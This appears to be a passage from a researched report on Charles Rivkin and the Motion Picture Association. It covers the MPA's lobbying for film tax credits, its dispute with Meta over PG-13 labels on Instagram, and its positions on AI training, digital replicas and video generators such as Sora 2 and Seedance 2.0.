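Rivkin told cinema owners in April 2026 that the MPA was "at the center of it all". The MPA was certainly active, but many others were involved too. The Washington Examiner gave much of the credit to the actor Jon Voight, one of Trump's "special ambassadors" to Hollywood, who met the president in the Oval Office on the day of the announcement. David Ellison, the head of Paramount, had also lobbied in person for a credit, and the Hollywood unions supported it.

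### Do the subsidies work?

The MPA's main evidence for the federal tax credit it wants is a study it commissioned. According to C21Media's *Federal tax credit could double US production to $38bn by 2035*, the study forecasts that a credit could double production spending in the United States. The study measures spending, but the more important question is how much the government would pay for each extra dollar of it.

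Suppose the forecast is right, all of the spending qualifies, and half of it would not have happened without the credit. The government would pay 20 cents on every dollar, including those the studios would have spent anyway, so each additional dollar of production would cost 40 cents in lost tax, before counting any tax on the new activity. If only a quarter of the spending were new, the cost would be 80 cents.

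Independent research on state programs gives reasons for doubt. The Los Angeles Times' *MPAA blasts USC over film tax credit report* (2016) described a University of Southern California study, which found that most incentives had "little to no sustained impact on employment or wage growth". The MPA objected that the study treated large and small incentives alike and that its data included people who work in cinemas and recording studios, whose jobs do not depend on where a film is shot. These criticisms are reasonable, because both problems could hide a real effect, but they do not show that the incentives had one.

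The association's own figures are less useful than the study it criticized. The Motion Picture Association's *Production Incentives* claims that a film shooting on location adds more than $670,000 a day to the local economy, and that "study after study" shows the programs working. The association also often cites the number of American jobs that the film and television industry supports, which it put at 2.7 million in January 2024 and 2.32 million in August 2025. Neither kind of figure estimates the effect of incentives, because much of this work would exist without them.

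Estimates of what film incentives return can differ widely, as they do in New York. In December 2025 the Motion Picture Association welcomed a study released by the state's economic development agency, saying it showed a positive return and more than $20 in local economic output for every dollar of incentive. A review for the state's tax department, completed two years earlier, measured tax revenue instead and estimated that New York recovered only about 31 cents for each dollar of film credit. Much of the disagreement is probably about how many productions would have gone elsewhere without the money.

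The case for a federal credit is better than the case for state credits in one respect, because the country gains some work when it attracts a film from Canada but little when Georgia attracts one from California. Most competing countries offer at least 30%, according to the Washington Examiner, and Saudi Arabia offers up to 60%. Even so, American taxpayers would be paying to move jobs that other governments also pay to attract, and those governments could raise their offers.

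The MPA is also on both sides of this competition. When it renewed Rivkin's contract in 2024, it credited him with protecting and improving incentives in Australia, Canada, France, Ireland, New Zealand and Spain, among other countries. It had also made progress on a new incentive in Mexico. It now argues that the United States needs a subsidy to compete with countries like these. This fits the interests of its members, which benefit from subsidies wherever they film, but it makes the MPA a poor guide to whether American taxpayers should fund one.

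### The ratings and Instagram

A panel of parents assigns the MPA's voluntary film ratings. In his 2026 CinemaCon address, published as *MPA Chairman and CEO Charles Rivkin Highlights State of the Industry* (Rivkin, 2026), Rivkin claimed that the ratings had 91% approval.

The ratings are probably popular with parents, but it isn't fair to compare their approval with a politician's, which also reflects the views of people who want nothing to do with him. The MPA's ratings body commissions its own surveys. The Motion Picture Association's *The American Motion Picture and Television Industry* describes one that covered 1,500 parents of children aged 5 to 16, and only families in which both parent and child had watched a film in the previous six months.

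In October 2025 Meta announced that PG-13 ratings would guide what teenagers saw on Instagram by default. A PG-13 rating warns parents that some material may be unsuitable for children under 13. The MPA had not agreed to this, and its lawyers demanded that Meta stop. They argued that the comparison was misleading because raters watch a whole film before judging it, while Instagram relies heavily on automated systems to sort an enormous number of posts. They also argued that parents might trust film ratings less if teenagers saw something shocking on Instagram.

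Meta replied that it had never claimed the MPA had rated or certified Instagram. It had acknowledged from the start that social media differs from films, and it said it wanted to give parents a standard they already understood. This defense is partly reasonable, since people often compare things to PG-13 films and don't need the MPA's permission to do so. But Meta was using the comparison to promote a product while facing lawsuits and investigations over children's safety, and many parents could have taken it for an endorsement by the MPA.

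The companies settled the matter around the end of March 2026. Rivkin told the cinema owners that Meta had "agreed to the limits we demanded", but he did not explain what the limits were. His account comes from one side of the dispute, which may have wanted to present the settlement as a win.

Rivkin told cinema owners that the label was worth defending because the ratings had for decades "protected us all" from the kind of scrutiny that social media companies now face. The MPA created the system partly to keep governments from censoring films, and it still protects the industry as well as serving parents.

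## What has he said about artificial intelligence for the studios?

Rivkin made his first prominent statement on AI on September 13, 2023, at the first of the AI Insight Forums, closed meetings that Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer and three other senators held late that year. More than 60 senators came to hear from roughly twenty guests. The guests included many heads of technology companies, such as Sam Altman of OpenAI, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Sundar Pichai of Google and Elon Musk.

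Meredith Stiehm, president of the Writers Guild of America West, was also a guest. Her members had been on strike against the studios since May, and the actors had walked out in July. Both unions wanted limits on how the studios could use AI.

In *Charles Rivkin Remarks for U.S. Senate AI Insight Forums Kick-Off*, Rivkin (2023) argued that the film industry had survived sound, color, television and the internet by adapting to each. He called AI "another powerful tool in the hands of human creators". He acknowledged "legitimate concerns" about it and told the senators the industry was working with the unions "to establish common ground". He welcomed a discussion of legislation, as long as it dealt with the risks without stifling innovation or compromising the First Amendment. He drew on his years as a diplomat to argue that America's future leadership, including in national security, depended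 on outcompeting "rivals who seek supremacy" in AI.

The line about common ground was optimistic, since two unions were on strike. The studios also bargain through the Alliance of Motion Picture and Television Producers, not the MPA. The writers settled two weeks later and the actors in November. Holtgrewe (2023) wrote in *AI Insight Forum*, a statement for the crew union IATSE, that AI was the last issue under negotiation in both strikes.

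Rivkin did not mention copyright in his prepared text, which is surprising given how much he has said about it since. He may have left it out because Schumer had already listed it as a subject for a later forum.

### The copyright case

That forum took place on November 29, 2023, and the MPA sent one of its lawyers, Ben Sheffner. The main dispute was about training. Developers build AI models by copying enormous numbers of works and having the model learn patterns from them. They argue that this is fair use, the US rule that allows some uses of copyrighted work without permission. Judges decide each case by weighing four factors:

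- the purpose of the use, including whether it is commercial
- the nature of the original work
- how much of the work the user took
- the effect on the market for the original

The studios' position on AI was more moderate than their lawsuits against pirates might suggest. In the *Statement of the Motion Picture Association, Inc. for the AI Insight Forum* (2023), the association rejected both the claim that training is always fair use and the claim that it never is. More than a dozen lawsuits were already under way, and the association trusted the courts to apply existing law to them. It called new copyright legislation "not warranted or advisable at this time".

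The MPA saw benefits in having AI developers keep records of what they train on, so that the public and regulators could judge whether the developers had acted lawfully. But it wanted an exception for studios that build tools from their own or licensed films. It also opposed any requirement to label AI in entertainment, such as in a scene of a superhero flying between skyscrapers.

IATSE, which represents more than 170,000 behind-the-scenes workers, sent Vanessa Holtgrewe. She agreed with the MPA that AI could be a useful tool, that developers should keep records and that Congress should not widen fair use. But she called AI "the next frontier of large-scale online piracy" and wanted developers to get permission and pay before training on anyone's work. IATSE's members do not own the copyrights in the films they make, but payments from licensing films help to fund their health and pension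 plans.

The two sides differed most about jobs. Holtgrewe warned that employers wanted to use generative AI in ways that posed "an existential threat to certain jobs", and imagined animators hired as freelancers to tidy up what a machine had drawn. The MPA wrote that AI would free artists from "tedious and repetitive tasks". Its main example was rotoscoping, in which artists alter a shot frame by frame to fit computer-generated images into it. The MPA did not discuss the possibility that a tool that removes this tedium may also remove some of the jobs.

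### Digital replicas

A digital replica is a computer-made imitation of a real person's voice or likeness. Copyright does not cover a person's face or voice, and state laws on the subject mostly deal with advertising and merchandise. A studio could therefore use an AI imitation of an actor in a film, and the actor might have little protection outside the union's contract.

The MPA accepted that performers had a legitimate complaint and that Congress could act on it, but it wanted a narrow law. Sheffner (2024), in *Summary of Ex Parte Meeting on May 13, 2024*, told the Copyright Office that the law should focus on replicas that replace performances by living performers. He also wanted it to override state laws on replicas in films and television. He asked for these exemptions:

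- documentaries, biographical dramas and any other portrayal of a person as himself or herself, however fictional
- news, sports, and uses with political, educational or public interest value
- comment, criticism, scholarship, satire and parody
- brief or incidental uses
- uses that a union contract already covers
- advertisements for works that use replicas in these ways

The first two would not apply if the maker intended to pass the work off as an authentic recording and succeeded.

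Sheffner argued that replicas continue what makeup and prosthetics have always done, and that the First Amendment protects films about real people. His argument works well for satire and documentaries. But the first exemption would seem to let a studio make a drama about a living actor, with the actor's replica in the leading role, without asking permission, which is quite close to the harm the law is supposed to prevent.

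The NO FAKES Act would give everyone a federal right over digital replicas of their voice and likeness. People could sue those who make unauthorized replicas and, in some cases, the platforms that host them. The MPA endorsed the version that senators introduced in July 2024, which had exemptions for expressive works but also covered replicas of dead people. Congress had still not passed the bill in March 2026, when Rivkin urged "swift action" on it.

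### A firmer tone

By 2025, AI developers were asking the government to settle the question of training on copyrighted work in their favor. In March, OpenAI told the White House that the race with China would effectively be over if Chinese developers could use any data they liked and American developers lost fair use.

The MPA answered this argument in a letter to a Senate hearing on July 16, 2025, reprinted in the U.S. Senate's *Addendum to Too Big to Prosecute?* (2025). The letter was from Hap Rigby, the MPA's senior vice president for federal government affairs, not Rivkin. Rigby wrote that America would not beat China by "gutting our country's global intellectual property dominance". He said Congress should reject any blanket exception for AI and encourage developers to obtain works lawfully, for example by licensing them. He particularly objected to training on pirated copies.

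Rigby's tone was sharper than the MPA's in 2023, but the legal position had hardly changed. He repeated, almost word for word, the MPA's earlier statement that AI training is neither always nor never fair use. Several conservative groups were much blunter in a letter to the same hearing. They dismissed "phony national security concerns" and said developers should have to get a license.

The studios have been more aggressive about what AI models produce. Output is often easier to challenge than training, since anyone can compare a generated Darth Vader with the original. Disney and Universal sued the image generator Midjourney in June 2025, and Warner Bros. Discovery followed in September. The MPA publicly commented on both lawsuits.

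OpenAI released Sora 2, an app that makes short videos from written descriptions, on September 30, 2025. Users quickly filled it with famous characters, because OpenAI at first left it to copyright owners to object. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised owners more control within days. On October 6, in an MPA statement (2025), Rivkin replied that preventing infringement "remains their responsibility – not rightsholders'", and called for "immediate and decisive action".

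Rivkin had a fairly strong case. Mark Lemley, a Stanford law professor, said in CNBC's *AI Sam Altman and the Sora copyright gamble* (2025) that many of the cartoon videos would infringe copyright and that OpenAI was inviting lawsuits. Disney instead agreed in December 2025 to license more than 200 characters to Sora and invest $1 billion in OpenAI. OpenAI has since shut Sora down. The MPA notes this on its AI policy page, *Fostering Responsible Innovation*, but does not claim credit for it.

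### Seedance 2.0

ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, launched its video generator Seedance 2.0 on February 12, 2026. Users soon made realistic clips of Tom Cruise fighting Brad Pitt and of superheroes in new combinations. Rivkin said the same day that the service lacked "meaningful safeguards" and should "immediately cease its infringing activity" (Mann, 2026, *MPA's Rivkin calls out ByteDance infringement*).

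Disney, Paramount, Netflix, Warner Bros. and Sony each sent ByteDance a legal demand to stop. By February 16, ByteDance had promised to "strengthen current safeguards", according to AFP's *ByteDance vows to boost safeguards after AI model infringement claims* (2026).

The MPA sent ByteDance its own cease-and-desist letter on February 20. Axios' *Motion Picture Association sends cease-and-desist letter to ByteDance over Seedance 2.0* (2026) reported that it was the association's first to a major AI company. According to The Decoder's *Hollywood's MPA calls Bytedance's Seedance 2.0 a machine built for systemic infringement*, the MPA called the letter a "collective industry response" and objected to the model's training as well as its output. The MPA accused ByteDance of training the model on the studios' films without permission and then releasing it without safeguards.

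ByteDance then seems to have suspended the model's worldwide release, according to a report by The Information relayed in the blog post *Hollywood just killed ByteDance's AI video model*. On March 17, Senators Peter Welch and Marsha Blackburn urged the company to shut the model down altogether, according to *Welch, Blackburn, Urge ByteDance to Immediately Shut Down 'Seedance 2.0'* (2026), an announcement from Welch's office.

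ByteDance kept it running and added restrictions. According to *ByteDance Bids for Video Leadership*, the version in CapCut, ByteDance's video editor, put an invisible watermark on each video and blocked uploaded images of real faces or copyrighted characters. These measures address only part of the problem, because a user can also describe a character in words.

At CinemaCon that April, Rivkin told cinema owners that ByteDance had taken the MPA's feedback after "our swift and bold action". The MPA did object quickly in public, but ByteDance had promised better safeguards four days before the MPA sent its letter. Some individual studios had already threatened ByteDance by then, so they deserve some of the credit.

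The Motion Picture Association and ByteDance signed a memorandum of understanding on August 17, 2026. It covers Seedance and ByteDance's image generator, Seedream, in TikTok, CapCut and other services. Rivkin praised "constructive engagement" with ByteDance in Piracy Monitor's *Motion Picture Assn and Bytedance strike MOU for IP protection guidelines* (2026). This appears to be his most recent public statement on AI. John Rogovin, ByteDance's general counsel and a former general counsel of Warner Bros., approved the agreement's public message for ByteDance.

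Neither side has explained what the safeguards are, as The Next Web's *ByteDance signs a copyright pact with Hollywood's MPA* pointed out, so the agreement is hard to judge. The companies announced no license and no payment for past training, so the MPA apparently got better control over output and left its complaint about training unresolved.

### Is it a "false choice"?

Rivkin answered the developers most fully in the CinemaCon address. He said some people wanted to "sweep away copyright" to keep pace with America's rivals, but he called this a "false choice" because the country could respect the law and still be open to new technology. He described protecting copyright as "non-negotiable".

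The developers make two arguments, one about the law and one about China. The legal argument is that a model learns general patterns from works and uses them to make something new, much as a human artist does. Two federal judges in San Francisco partly accepted this in June 2025. One found that Anthropic's training on books was fair use, but that keeping a library of pirated copies was not, and the company later settled for $1.5 billion. The other ruled for Meta because the writers suing it presented too little evidence of harm. He added that training without permission would often be illegal, since a flood of AI-written books could ruin the market for human ones.

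These cases concerned books and language models. A studio suing over a video generator may find it easier to show harm, especially if the generator produces the studio's characters on request.

The argument about China is that American companies will fall behind if they need permission for everything and their Chinese competitors do not. Rivkin is right that respect for copyright and progress in AI can coexist to some degree. Developers have already bought licenses from publishers, and American AI companies became the world's leaders under strong copyright law. The military case for training on superhero films also looks weak, although developers hope that video will teach models how the physical world behaves.

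But "false choice" suggests that protecting copyright doesn't hurt American AI at all, and Rivkin gave no evidence for that. The MPA believes ByteDance trained Seedance 2.0 on films without permission, and the model ranked in the top two on two leaderboards for video models. If the MPA is right, ignoring copyright may have helped a Chinese company compete. It would be more accurate to say that protecting copyright puts American AI at some disadvantage, perhaps a small one, and is still worth doing.

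Rivkin has also become more careful about how he talks about the AI race. In 2023 he told senators that the way they regulated AI would decide whether America kept its lead, a statement developers could now quote in support of their position. He has not contradicted himself, because he was not arguing for weaker copyright then.

The opposition extends beyond AI companies to the Electronic Frontier Foundation, which also fights the MPA over site blocking. The foundation has long argued that training is usually fair use and that compulsory payments would favor the richest developers. McSherry and Noble (2026), in *Rewriting Copyright Law for Generative AI Would Hurt Everyone*, made that case again in October and objected to seeing the lawsuits as a fight between David and Goliath. The MPA also opposes rewriting the law, but it expects the existing law to produce a different result.

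### Courts and Congress

The White House's National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence, published on March 20, 2026, supports letting the courts decide whether AI companies may train their models on copyrighted material. It states the administration's view that such training is lawful but acknowledges that others disagree. President Trump had said in July 2025 that AI companies could not be expected to pay for every article and book their models learned from.

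Rivkin welcomed the framework the same day. In a statement published by the MPA (2026), he commended the administration for recognizing the disagreement and supporting voluntary licensing, but he did not mention its opinion that the developers were right. This was sensible lobbying, since the studios had avoided the outcome they feared most, an exemption for AI, and had little to gain from drawing attention to that opinion.

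As of late November, the courts had not settled whether AI training is lawful, according to Giella (2026) in *How the next Congress will tackle AI copyright questions*. Harfield (2026), in *Top Noteworthy Copyright Stories from November 2026*, counted eight new AI copyright cases that month. The litigation against OpenAI is also continuing, and the Copyright Alliance (2026), which represents copyright owners, filed a brief in it on October 29.

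Congress has several proposals on AI and copyright but has not passed a general law. One proposal, the TRAIN Act, would let copyright owners use subpoenas to find out whether a developer had trained on their work. Giella thinks the Congress that meets in January might be the first to take up comprehensive legislation. The MPA has reason to be wary of a broad bill, because it could include the exemption the MPA has been trying to prevent.

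### Owners and users

The studios own some of the most valuable copyrights in the world, and they want to make films with AI. AFP's *A once wary Hollywood slowly warms to AI* (2026) reported in July that Hollywood was forming partnerships with AI start-ups. Netflix had already used generative AI to show a building collapsing in the 2025 Argentine series *El Eternauta*. Amazon, another MPA member, develops its own AI models and has invested billions of dollars in Anthropic.

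This double interest explains much of what the MPA asks for. It wants developers to pay for films and keep records, but it doesn't want studios that train on their own material to have to keep them. It supports a right against digital replicas, with exemptions for many of the ways a filmmaker might use one. If the MPA still needs its members' unanimous agreement, it could hardly declare all unlicensed training illegal without Amazon's consent.

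The studios also have a commercial reason to keep people involved. A federal appeals court ruled in 2025 that a work needs a human author to receive copyright. A studio that used AI to generate a whole film might therefore be unable to stop others from copying it. When Rivkin says that AI should "enhance human creativity, not replace it", he is defending the studios' copyrights as well as their workers.

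That principle does not protect any particular job, because a film can have enough human authorship for copyright with far fewer animators than studios employ today. In the forum and CinemaCon speeches, Rivkin did not say how many jobs AI might eliminate or what the studios owed the people who lost them. At CinemaCon he warned that illegally made videos threatened the livelihoods of "the entire creative workforce", but he was talking about other companies' AI.

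### Risks outside Hollywood

In his best-known statements, Rivkin has said little about the dangers of AI to anyone outside the film business. At the 2023 forum he mentioned "downside risks" without naming any, and he raised national security to argue that America should win, not that the technology might be unsafe. In 2026 he told cinema owners that nobody should ignore AI's "potential dangers", but he described only those to copyright and the film business.

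He came closest to a wider concern in his response to the White House framework, when he supported a law to protect Americans generally, not only performers, from abusive digital replicas. In its statement for the November 2023 forum, the MPA also called deceptive videos of political candidates "concerning" and suggested Congress might consider requiring labels for them.
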